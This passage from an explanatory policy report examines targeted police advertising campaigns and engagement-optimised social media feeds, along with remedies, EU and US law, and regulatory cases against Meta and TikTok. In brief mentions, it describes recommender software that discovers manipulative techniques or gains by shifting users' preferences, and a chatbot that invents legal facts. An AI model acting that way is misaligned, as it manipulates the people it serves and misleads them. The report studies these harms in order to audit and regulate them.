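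Counter-extremism work has the same difficulty. The Redirect Method places advertisements beside searches for extremist material and sends people who click to videos that argue against it. In a 2018 study of American campaigns, published by the research organisation RAND, Helmus and Klein found that people clicked on these advertisements about as often as on commercial ones. The advertisements got attention, but click rates don't measure whether anybody abandoned extremist views or how many of the people clicking held them in the first place.

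### The search advertisements that may have worked

The best evidence that a police campaign reduced crime comes from a campaign against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month, and many of the victims are people playing online games. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal.

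Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, tracked attacks over five years using decoy computers that attackers unknowingly used to bounce traffic at their victims. They compared the growth in attacks on British and American targets:

| | Slope of the trend in 2017 | Slope while the advertisements ran |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 |

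If British attacks had accelerated in the same proportion as American ones, the British slope would have risen to about 4.1. Instead, it fell to almost zero, while attacks kept growing in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia until at least April. The NCA's advertisements are a plausible explanation, since they appeared only in Britain, and British and American attackers use many of the same forums.

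The NCA did not randomly choose which countries saw the advertisements, though, so something else that happened in Britain could be responsible. A British teenager received a suspended sentence for his part in a booter on 19 December 2017, just before the campaign began. The researchers found that attacks on British targets fell by about a fifth around that time, but only for three weeks, which is too short to explain why attacks stayed flat for six months. Police visits may also have contributed, and that is harder to rule out. Andrić and Kasirzadeh describe the advertisements as one part of a programme in which officers also visited young people at home, spoke to their parents and invited them to workshops.

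The researchers could see only where the victims were, so they also had to assume that people mostly attack others in their own country. They describe the reduction as lasting, but the flat period ended in August 2018 with a large spike, and attacks then began to grow again. This fits a warning that works while people can see it, and doesn't suggest that six months of advertising permanently changed what young gamers think of cyberattacks.

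This campaign also had advantages that most others lack. A person searching for a booter has shown an interest in buying an attack, so the NCA did not have to infer that interest from his hobbies or postcode. The message was a true statement about the law, it reached people as they were deciding, and it openly discouraged a specific act. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that fear-based messages will deter refugees or that a film will reduce sexual violence.

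Persuasion may not be the best tool even against booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of later police action, reports that the NCA and the Dutch police bought more search advertisements. It also reports that booters almost disappeared from search engines after the NCA sent Google at least 25 requests in 2024 to remove them from search results. Removing a listing doesn't require profiling or frightening the person searching.

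Lists that rank people by risk have a worse record. In 2013, police in Chicago began a pilot that ranked people by predicted risk of involvement in gun violence and gave the names to local commanders for preventive work. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One likely reason is that officers used the list to look for suspects. A force that builds an advertising audience from police records could easily use it the same way, although Chicago's list was not such an audience.

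### What generative AI could change

Researchers on influence policing have so far mostly discussed generative AI as something police might use in the future. Collier and colleagues expected police forces, like large brands, to be cautious about letting software write messages live, and predicted chatbots inside advertisements. Horgan and colleagues warn that targeting people more individually could make stereotyped profiles worse.

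The most immediate risk is that software can write messages faster than people can check them. If a lawyer needs ten minutes for each message, reviewing one for each of 550 segments takes about 92 hours. If software writes ten versions per segment, the review takes 917 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work. A force would be tempted to check only a sample. Tailoring by language model hasn't clearly made messages more persuasive in experiments, so the extra work might bring no benefit. And if a police chatbot invents a fact about the law, readers have more reason to believe it than if it came from a sales chatbot.

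### Who should check, and what the public should see

Police Scotland runs four or five of these campaigns a year through one central team, which can veto bad proposals from elsewhere in the force. Collier and colleagues think this largely explains why they found none of the worst practices there. But the safeguard depends on the judgement of a few people and could disappear when they change jobs. Collier and colleagues recommend a formal ethical review within each force. Andrić and Kasirzadeh want an independent body outside government to oversee campaigns because, they argue, the government shouldn't judge its own messages. An internal panel would know more about the operation and could act faster, while an outside body would find it easier to say no to a minister. The migrant campaign came from a government department, so a panel inside the police would not have reviewed it.

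Collier and colleagues also propose a public register showing the full content and targeting of every marketing campaign the public sector pays for. The public now depends on what platforms choose to publish. Meta removed the migrant advertisements because they lacked the required disclaimer, and they appear in its archive only because the company noticed that they dealt with public policy.

The main objection to publishing targeting details is that they can reveal secrets. Counter-terrorism police have aimed advertisements at the postcodes of high-security government buildings, and those postcodes are now in Meta's archive. The far-right campaign targeted a list of small villages, whose residents might be upset to learn that they were on it. Collier and colleagues declined to name the charity behind that campaign, in case somebody attacked it. They suggest keeping sensitive operational data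 out of targeting. A register could also publish the content and the types of category immediately and the exact locations later, since there is much less reason to keep secret that a campaign used Afro-textured hair as a category.

### The order of a review

1. Start with the purpose. The force should name the behaviour it wants to change and explain why the audience is able to change it. Police Scotland's team once refused a campaign because many of the offenders had health problems that no advertisement could fix, and because it would not ask victims to change their behaviour. If the real aim is to improve the force's image, as when West Midlands Police hired influencers partly to "generate positive sentiment around policing", the proposal should admit it.

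2. Ask for a reason for every category used to define the audience, and for an estimate of how many recipients are actually at risk. The Scottish hospitals pass this test because injured people go there. The reviewer should also ask who will miss out on help because they don't fit the profile.

3. Put the sender's name on the advertisement. If the force wants an exception, someone senior outside the communications team should approve it in writing and set a date for disclosing it.

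4. Set one exposure cap per person across all segments and platforms. No platform can see what the others show, so the force has to divide the total between them. Five showings a week over five platforms means one on each. Afterwards, it should ask each platform how often the most exposed 1 per cent saw the advertisement.

5. Choose the comparison group before launch. Advertisers can target by place, so a force can run the campaign in a random half of its towns and compare offences in the two halves. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall, it needs about 1,500 expected offences in each half, and more if crime varies a lot between towns. For rarer offences, several forces would have to work together. The design fails if the campaign goes viral, because the other towns see it too. It can also mislead when a campaign encourages victims to come forward, since recorded offences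 may rise while actual offences fall, so the force should add an anonymous survey. If it can't randomise, it can compare the change in places with a campaign to the change in places without one. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, applied this design to seven police campaigns and noted how little research there was on whether such advertising works.

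6. Decide how to measure harm, and give that measure the power to stop the campaign. Useful measures include calls to helplines, complaints, and trust in the police among the communities that receive the most advertising. The reviewer should ask people who were not at risk how the message made them feel. A force that tests an advertisement only on its intended audience will miss most of the people in the earlier example who received it by mistake.

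7. Publish the content, the sender, the cost, the targeting and the results, including the results of campaigns that failed. Without a record of failures, another force may copy a campaign because it was famous. More than twenty organisations asked Police Scotland about "That Guy", and the Home Office modelled a campaign on it, although nobody had been able to measure whether it changed the behaviour of the men it was made for.

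## Choosing a correction

A correction works only if it addresses the cause that the earlier checks found. For example, adding a settings menu to a feed whose formula rewards quarrels leaves that reward in place, while improving the formula for everybody may not help one user who can't get a topic out of her feed.

| What the checks found | First correction to try | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
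| The objective rewards something users don't value | New weights, surveys, or agreement across groups | Some engagement |
| Users can't stop something they don't want | A control with a stated effect and duration | Many people may never open it |
| Nobody can see whether there is harm | A holdout group, an outside audit, data for researchers | Slow, and fixes nothing by itself |
| The harm grows with repetition | A cap on exposure | Also limits people who benefit |
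| The system gains by changing its users | A shorter planning horizon or a penalty for preference shifts | Engagement, and it is hard to verify |
| The tool doesn't suit its setting or audience | Withdrawal from that setting | Loses the good uses there too |

### Changing what the feed rewards

Most alternatives to engagement start by asking users. People answer surveys about very few posts, so the operator trains a model to predict their answers and adds the prediction to the formula:

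score = engagement score + w × P(user would call the post worthwhile)

In the earlier example, a complaint about parking outranked a friend's new kitchen by 0.65 to 0.35. Suppose the user has a 60 per cent chance of calling the kitchen post worthwhile and a 20 per cent chance of calling the complaint worthwhile. With w at 0.5, the complaint still ranks higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The kitchen post ranks higher only if w is above 0.75. A company can therefore truthfully say it has added a survey to its formula when the feed has hardly changed, so an assessor should ask how many posts changed places.

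Facebook tried a strong and a weak version of this idea. It asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to predict their answers. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that demoting the "bad" posts reduced objectionable material but also made people open Facebook less often. When the company demoted them less strongly, more of them stayed in people's feeds but visits no longer fell, and it adopted that version. The loss of visits therefore depends on how strongly the operator demotes posts, so a team should test several strengths before concluding that a remedy reduces use too much. The industry and academic experts at the workshop mentioned earlier found that surveys and quality signals can even raise retention.

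Surveys can also favour users' own political side, as the Twitter experiment with re-sorted tweets showed. Ranking by agreement across groups is meant to avoid this. Suppose 90 per cent of one party's supporters and 20 per cent of the other's approve of post A, while half of each approve of post B. Post A has the higher average (55 against 50), but post B ranks higher if the software uses each post's approval in the group that likes it less. X uses a related method for Community Notes, which are corrections that users write under misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

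There is less evidence for ranking a whole feed this way. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five rankings, including one of this kind, and their combined effects were small. The method also has a drawback that engagement figures don't show. A post about a small religious minority, or an accurate report that embarrasses one party, may never win approval from both sides.

### Giving users a control that works

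On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could tell the feed in their own words what they want to see. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chatbot prompt for the main feed and for Reels, the short-video feed, along with an editable list of inferred interests. After a user clicks "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked. Meta says recommendations update in real time.

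Social Media Today quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as saying that choosing whom to follow "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape the feed once recommendations took over. Such controls address that problem, but Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* pointed out that Instagram's version of Meta's controls doesn't let users ask for fewer advertisements.

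In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who researches news recommender systems, asks what happens when a user's instruction conflicts with her later behaviour. Someone who read about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaited test results may want to stop seeing the subject afterwards. Meta combines her instruction with the signals it already uses, so if she opens one more article on the illness, the software may start recommending the subject again. Trattner wants an explicit removal to last for a stated time unless the user changes it. He would let a vaguer "show less" request adapt to what she does next.

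Older controls have a poor record. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with more than 22,000 volunteers. The "Not interested" button prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent. Meta's new controls may do better, since users can explain more in a sentence than with a button, but an immediate change in the feed doesn't show that the change will last.

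It is also unclear how many people will use these controls. Social Media Today predicted that people wouldn't use Instagram's version, but gave no figures. In the X experiment, about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed, so a simple, visible switch can attract a fair number of people. Most people still stay on the default, however. Controls are therefore a poor remedy for compulsive use, because they rely on the person who has trouble stopping to open the menu.

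An assessor can test a control by creating pairs of accounts with the same viewing history and using the control to remove a topic from one account in each pair. The assessor then plays one video related to the topic on both accounts and records how often the topic is recommended over the next month. If it makes up 8 per cent of recommendations on the untouched accounts and 6 per cent on the others, the control has reduced the topic's share by only a quarter. The assessor should also check what replaced the topic and whether ordinary users can explain what their instruction did.

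### Finding and limiting hidden harm

When nobody knows whether a new feature does harm, the operator can withhold it from a random group of users for a year or more and compare them with everyone else. Such a test would have exposed Facebook's mistake with extra notifications.

A holdout costs little. Suppose a platform with 100 million users withholds a feature that raises revenue by 2 per cent from 1 per cent of them. It gives up 0.02 per cent of its revenue and gets a comparison group of a million people, enough to detect an average effect of about 0.003 standard deviations. If one user in a thousand is especially vulnerable, the group contains about 1,000 such people, so the operator can study them separately. Like other experiments on individual users, though, a holdout misses any change in what people post.

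An outside audit helps most when the auditor runs tests, because an auditor who checks only that the company has a policy on compulsive use may miss that the product still encourages it. The auditor also needs some independence from the company that pays. Meta's August 2026 settlement with American states, described below, requires it to accept an auditor with wide access to information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general.

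Data access lets outside researchers ask questions that neither the company nor its auditor thought of. Researchers need the ranking changes and their dates as well as the posts, or they will run into the problem that Meta's 2020 emergency measures caused. A public register of police campaigns would serve a similar purpose.

Caps suit harms that come from repetition. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected that the more a user interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. An operator could limit such videos to, say, one recommendation in ten unless the user searches for them. The software would sometimes misclassify a video, and a cap might also remove videos that comfort a grieving user. A time limit is cruder still, because it leaves the feed's contents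 unchanged until the time runs out.

### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned using AI systems with subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and using them to exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

Both bans apply only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban on manipulative techniques also requires that the system appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

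The words "or the effect" cover some unintended manipulation, and the Act's preamble adds that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. But a company could argue that a technique its software discovered by itself was not "purposefully" manipulative. The requirement of significant harm excludes more cases. A therapy chatbot that encourages a gambler to steal might well meet it. A companion app that delays a goodbye by 90 seconds almost certainly doesn't, and a feed that makes people angrier would be hard to bring under the ban.

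The Digital Services Act, or DSA, regulates platforms and has no such threshold. Four of its rules are useful to an assessor:

- **Deceptive design (Article 25).** A platform may not design its interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users or materially impairs their free and informed choice. The rule doesn't apply where EU consumer or data-protection law already covers the practice, so older law governs many tricks aimed at shoppers.
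- **Recommender choice (Articles 27 and 38).** Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. The largest must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. As Trattner notes, neither article gives users a general right to reset their feeds.
- **Risk (Articles 34 and 35).** Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their design and algorithms every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing.
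- **Outside scrutiny (Articles 37 and 40).** The same services must pay for a yearly independent audit and give vetted researchers data on systemic risks.

The duty to assess risk best fits unintended manipulation, because a regulator has to show only that the company failed to assess a foreseeable risk properly or to do enough about it. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone planned the harm or that the software used a trick.

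Two other sets of rules are narrower. The EU's Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms rank their own products, but Franck and Peitz point out that it does not regulate the power to recommend as such. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets, but they are voluntary. The Commission is still preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may add rules on unfair personalisation.

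### What American law prohibits

The main federal law is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which the FTC enforces. It bans deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her choice. It also bans unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Neither test requires intent.

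A second law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, covers online subscriptions that renew automatically. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get express informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel. To get a civil penalty, the FTC must also show that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct broke the law.

The FTC used both laws against Amazon over its paid membership, Prime. It alleged that Amazon had signed people up without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of this, $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to about 35 million customers. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

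The case is a good model for the subscription page with small grey type, because a regulator could compare what people agreed to with what they understood, and the remedy was specific enough to check. It does not work well for a feed, whose users may know all the terms and still dislike what the feed does to them.

These laws overlap little in whom they cover:

| Law | Does it reach unintended manipulation? | Does it reach public bodies? |
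|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, if the effect is serious enough | Yes, including police, but not for national security or defence |
| DSA | Yes, mainly through the duty to assess risk | It covers the platform, not a police force that advertises there |
| FTC Act and subscription law | Yes, though penalties require knowledge | Not when a government acts as a government |

A police force that buys advertising could also argue that only the platform uses an AI system. Police Scotland is outside the AI Act when it advertises to people in Scotland. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a repeat of the Home Office's campaign in France and Belgium, because it can apply to an operator outside the EU if people in the EU receive what its system produces. Otherwise, British campaigns are subject to British data-protection and human-rights law, and to any review the force sets up itself.

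### Where the cases stand

The European Commission has not yet issued a final decision against any platform for addictive design. In February 2026, it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

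In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, even those on by default for teenagers. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable. The November finding on TikTok's rabbit holes and the December finding on Meta's scam advertisements are also preliminary. For the scam advertisements, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests verifying advertisers' identities and exchanging warnings with banks.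 The maximum fine in all these cases is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The Commission has finished some narrower cases. In 2024, TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw a programme that rewarded people for using its Lite app, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. heise online's *DSA Proceedings* reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for the deceptive design of its paid blue checkmark and its failure to give researchers data. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that TikTok settled a case on advertising transparency that same month, and that the Commission issued a preliminary finding on TikTok's data access in October 2025.

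American cases have moved faster. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* says the judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles award. Both companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

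A trial of claims by a group of states against Meta opened on 18 August and ended in a settlement eight days later. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18. These include a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Teenagers can also choose a non-personalised feed, and Meta must stop showing them like counts. EPIC, an American privacy group, adds that parents can make a chronological feed the default and that audits will last five years.

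The settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, as Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King points out in Tech Policy Press, so it is weaker than the Commission's proposals in that respect. The payment may also be smaller than the headline figure. PPC Land reports a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, depending on whether TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. Even the maximum, spread over ten years, is about 1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue each year, and Fortune (2026) described it as a tax of that size. The design changes could matter more than the money. Personal-injury and school-district cases continue.

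### Objections and replies

Adults who enjoy endless scrolling may think regulators should leave it alone. Regulators can address most of this objection by setting a default that users can change, since the company had already chosen a default for them. The objection still applies to a time limit that a 17-year-old can't lift herself. Justifying that limit requires evidence of harm to teenagers, which the experiments on adult users can't provide.

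Free speech is a more serious objection in the United States. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but still warns readers about celebrating the verdicts. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging other people's posts as protected expression, but left open how far this covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. A cap on sad videos depends on what the videos express, unlike a rule about disclosing a price or stopping notifications at night. I would therefore leave such caps to the operator and have the law require the operator to measure the harm and offer controls.

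Companies also object that better feeds lose money. The stronger Facebook trial and the simulated penalty for preference shifts suggest that some do. But Facebook lost no activity when it stopped counting angry reactions, so an operator can't assume a loss. If a remedy cuts only the minutes that users say they didn't want to spend, the lost revenue is part of what the remedy was meant to remove.

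People will also adapt to any new rule. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, explain that sellers change their prices and other choices when a platform changes its ranking. An evaluation that holds those choices fixed can find a benefit where there is a loss, or the reverse. If a feed rewards posts that users call worthwhile, publishers may learn to make trivial posts look important. The operator can keep one survey question out of the ranking formula and use it only to check results. If predicted worth rises while answers to that question get worse, publishers or the software have probably learned to raise the score without making posts more worthwhile.

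### A worked decision

In this invented example, a social network tests a new ranking that gives more weight to comments. After four weeks with a million users in each group, users spend 3 per cent more time on the app, but weekly complaints have risen from 20 to 26 per 10,000 users. The extra time would explain a rise to only 20.6. The team reads a sample of the complaints and finds that most concern political posts by strangers, which users also rate as less worthwhile than before.

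This suggests that comments are a bad proxy, because people comment on posts that annoy them. The team therefore tests two changes to the formula. It also tests a "show less" button, because that would be the easiest fix to launch.

| Version | Time spent | Weekly complaints per 10,000 users | Political posts rated worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | – | 20 | 55% |
| New ranking | +3.0% | 26 | 47% |
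| New ranking with a "show less" button | +2.9% | 25 | 48% |
| Extra weight only for comments between friends | +1.8% | 21 | 54% |
| The same, plus a survey term | +1.5% | 18 | 59% |

The button barely helps because few people use it. The last version loses half of the extra time but leaves users more satisfied than they were at the start, so based on these averages, the team should choose it.

The team then looks at the 1 per cent of users who see the most political posts. Their complaints were 200 per 10,000 under the old ranking and are 260 under the chosen version. The team adds a cap on political posts from strangers, which people can lift in their settings, and runs the test again. Complaints in this group fall to 205, close enough to the old figure that the difference could be chance, and the overall gain in time falls to 1.4 per cent.

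If the network is large enough to fall under the DSA's risk rules, the team also records the risk assessment and updates its public explanation of the ranking. It keeps the results for the rejected versions. If managers saw those results and launched the first version anyway, they could hardly call the harm unintended.

The company launches the capped version to 99 per cent of users and keeps the other 1 per cent on the old ranking for a year. Each month it asks both groups a survey question that the formula doesn't use, and it reports the heaviest users' answers separately. The team agrees in advance to restore the old ranking, regardless of time spent, if either the average user or the heaviest users are clearly less satisfied than their counterparts on the old ranking for two months in a row.
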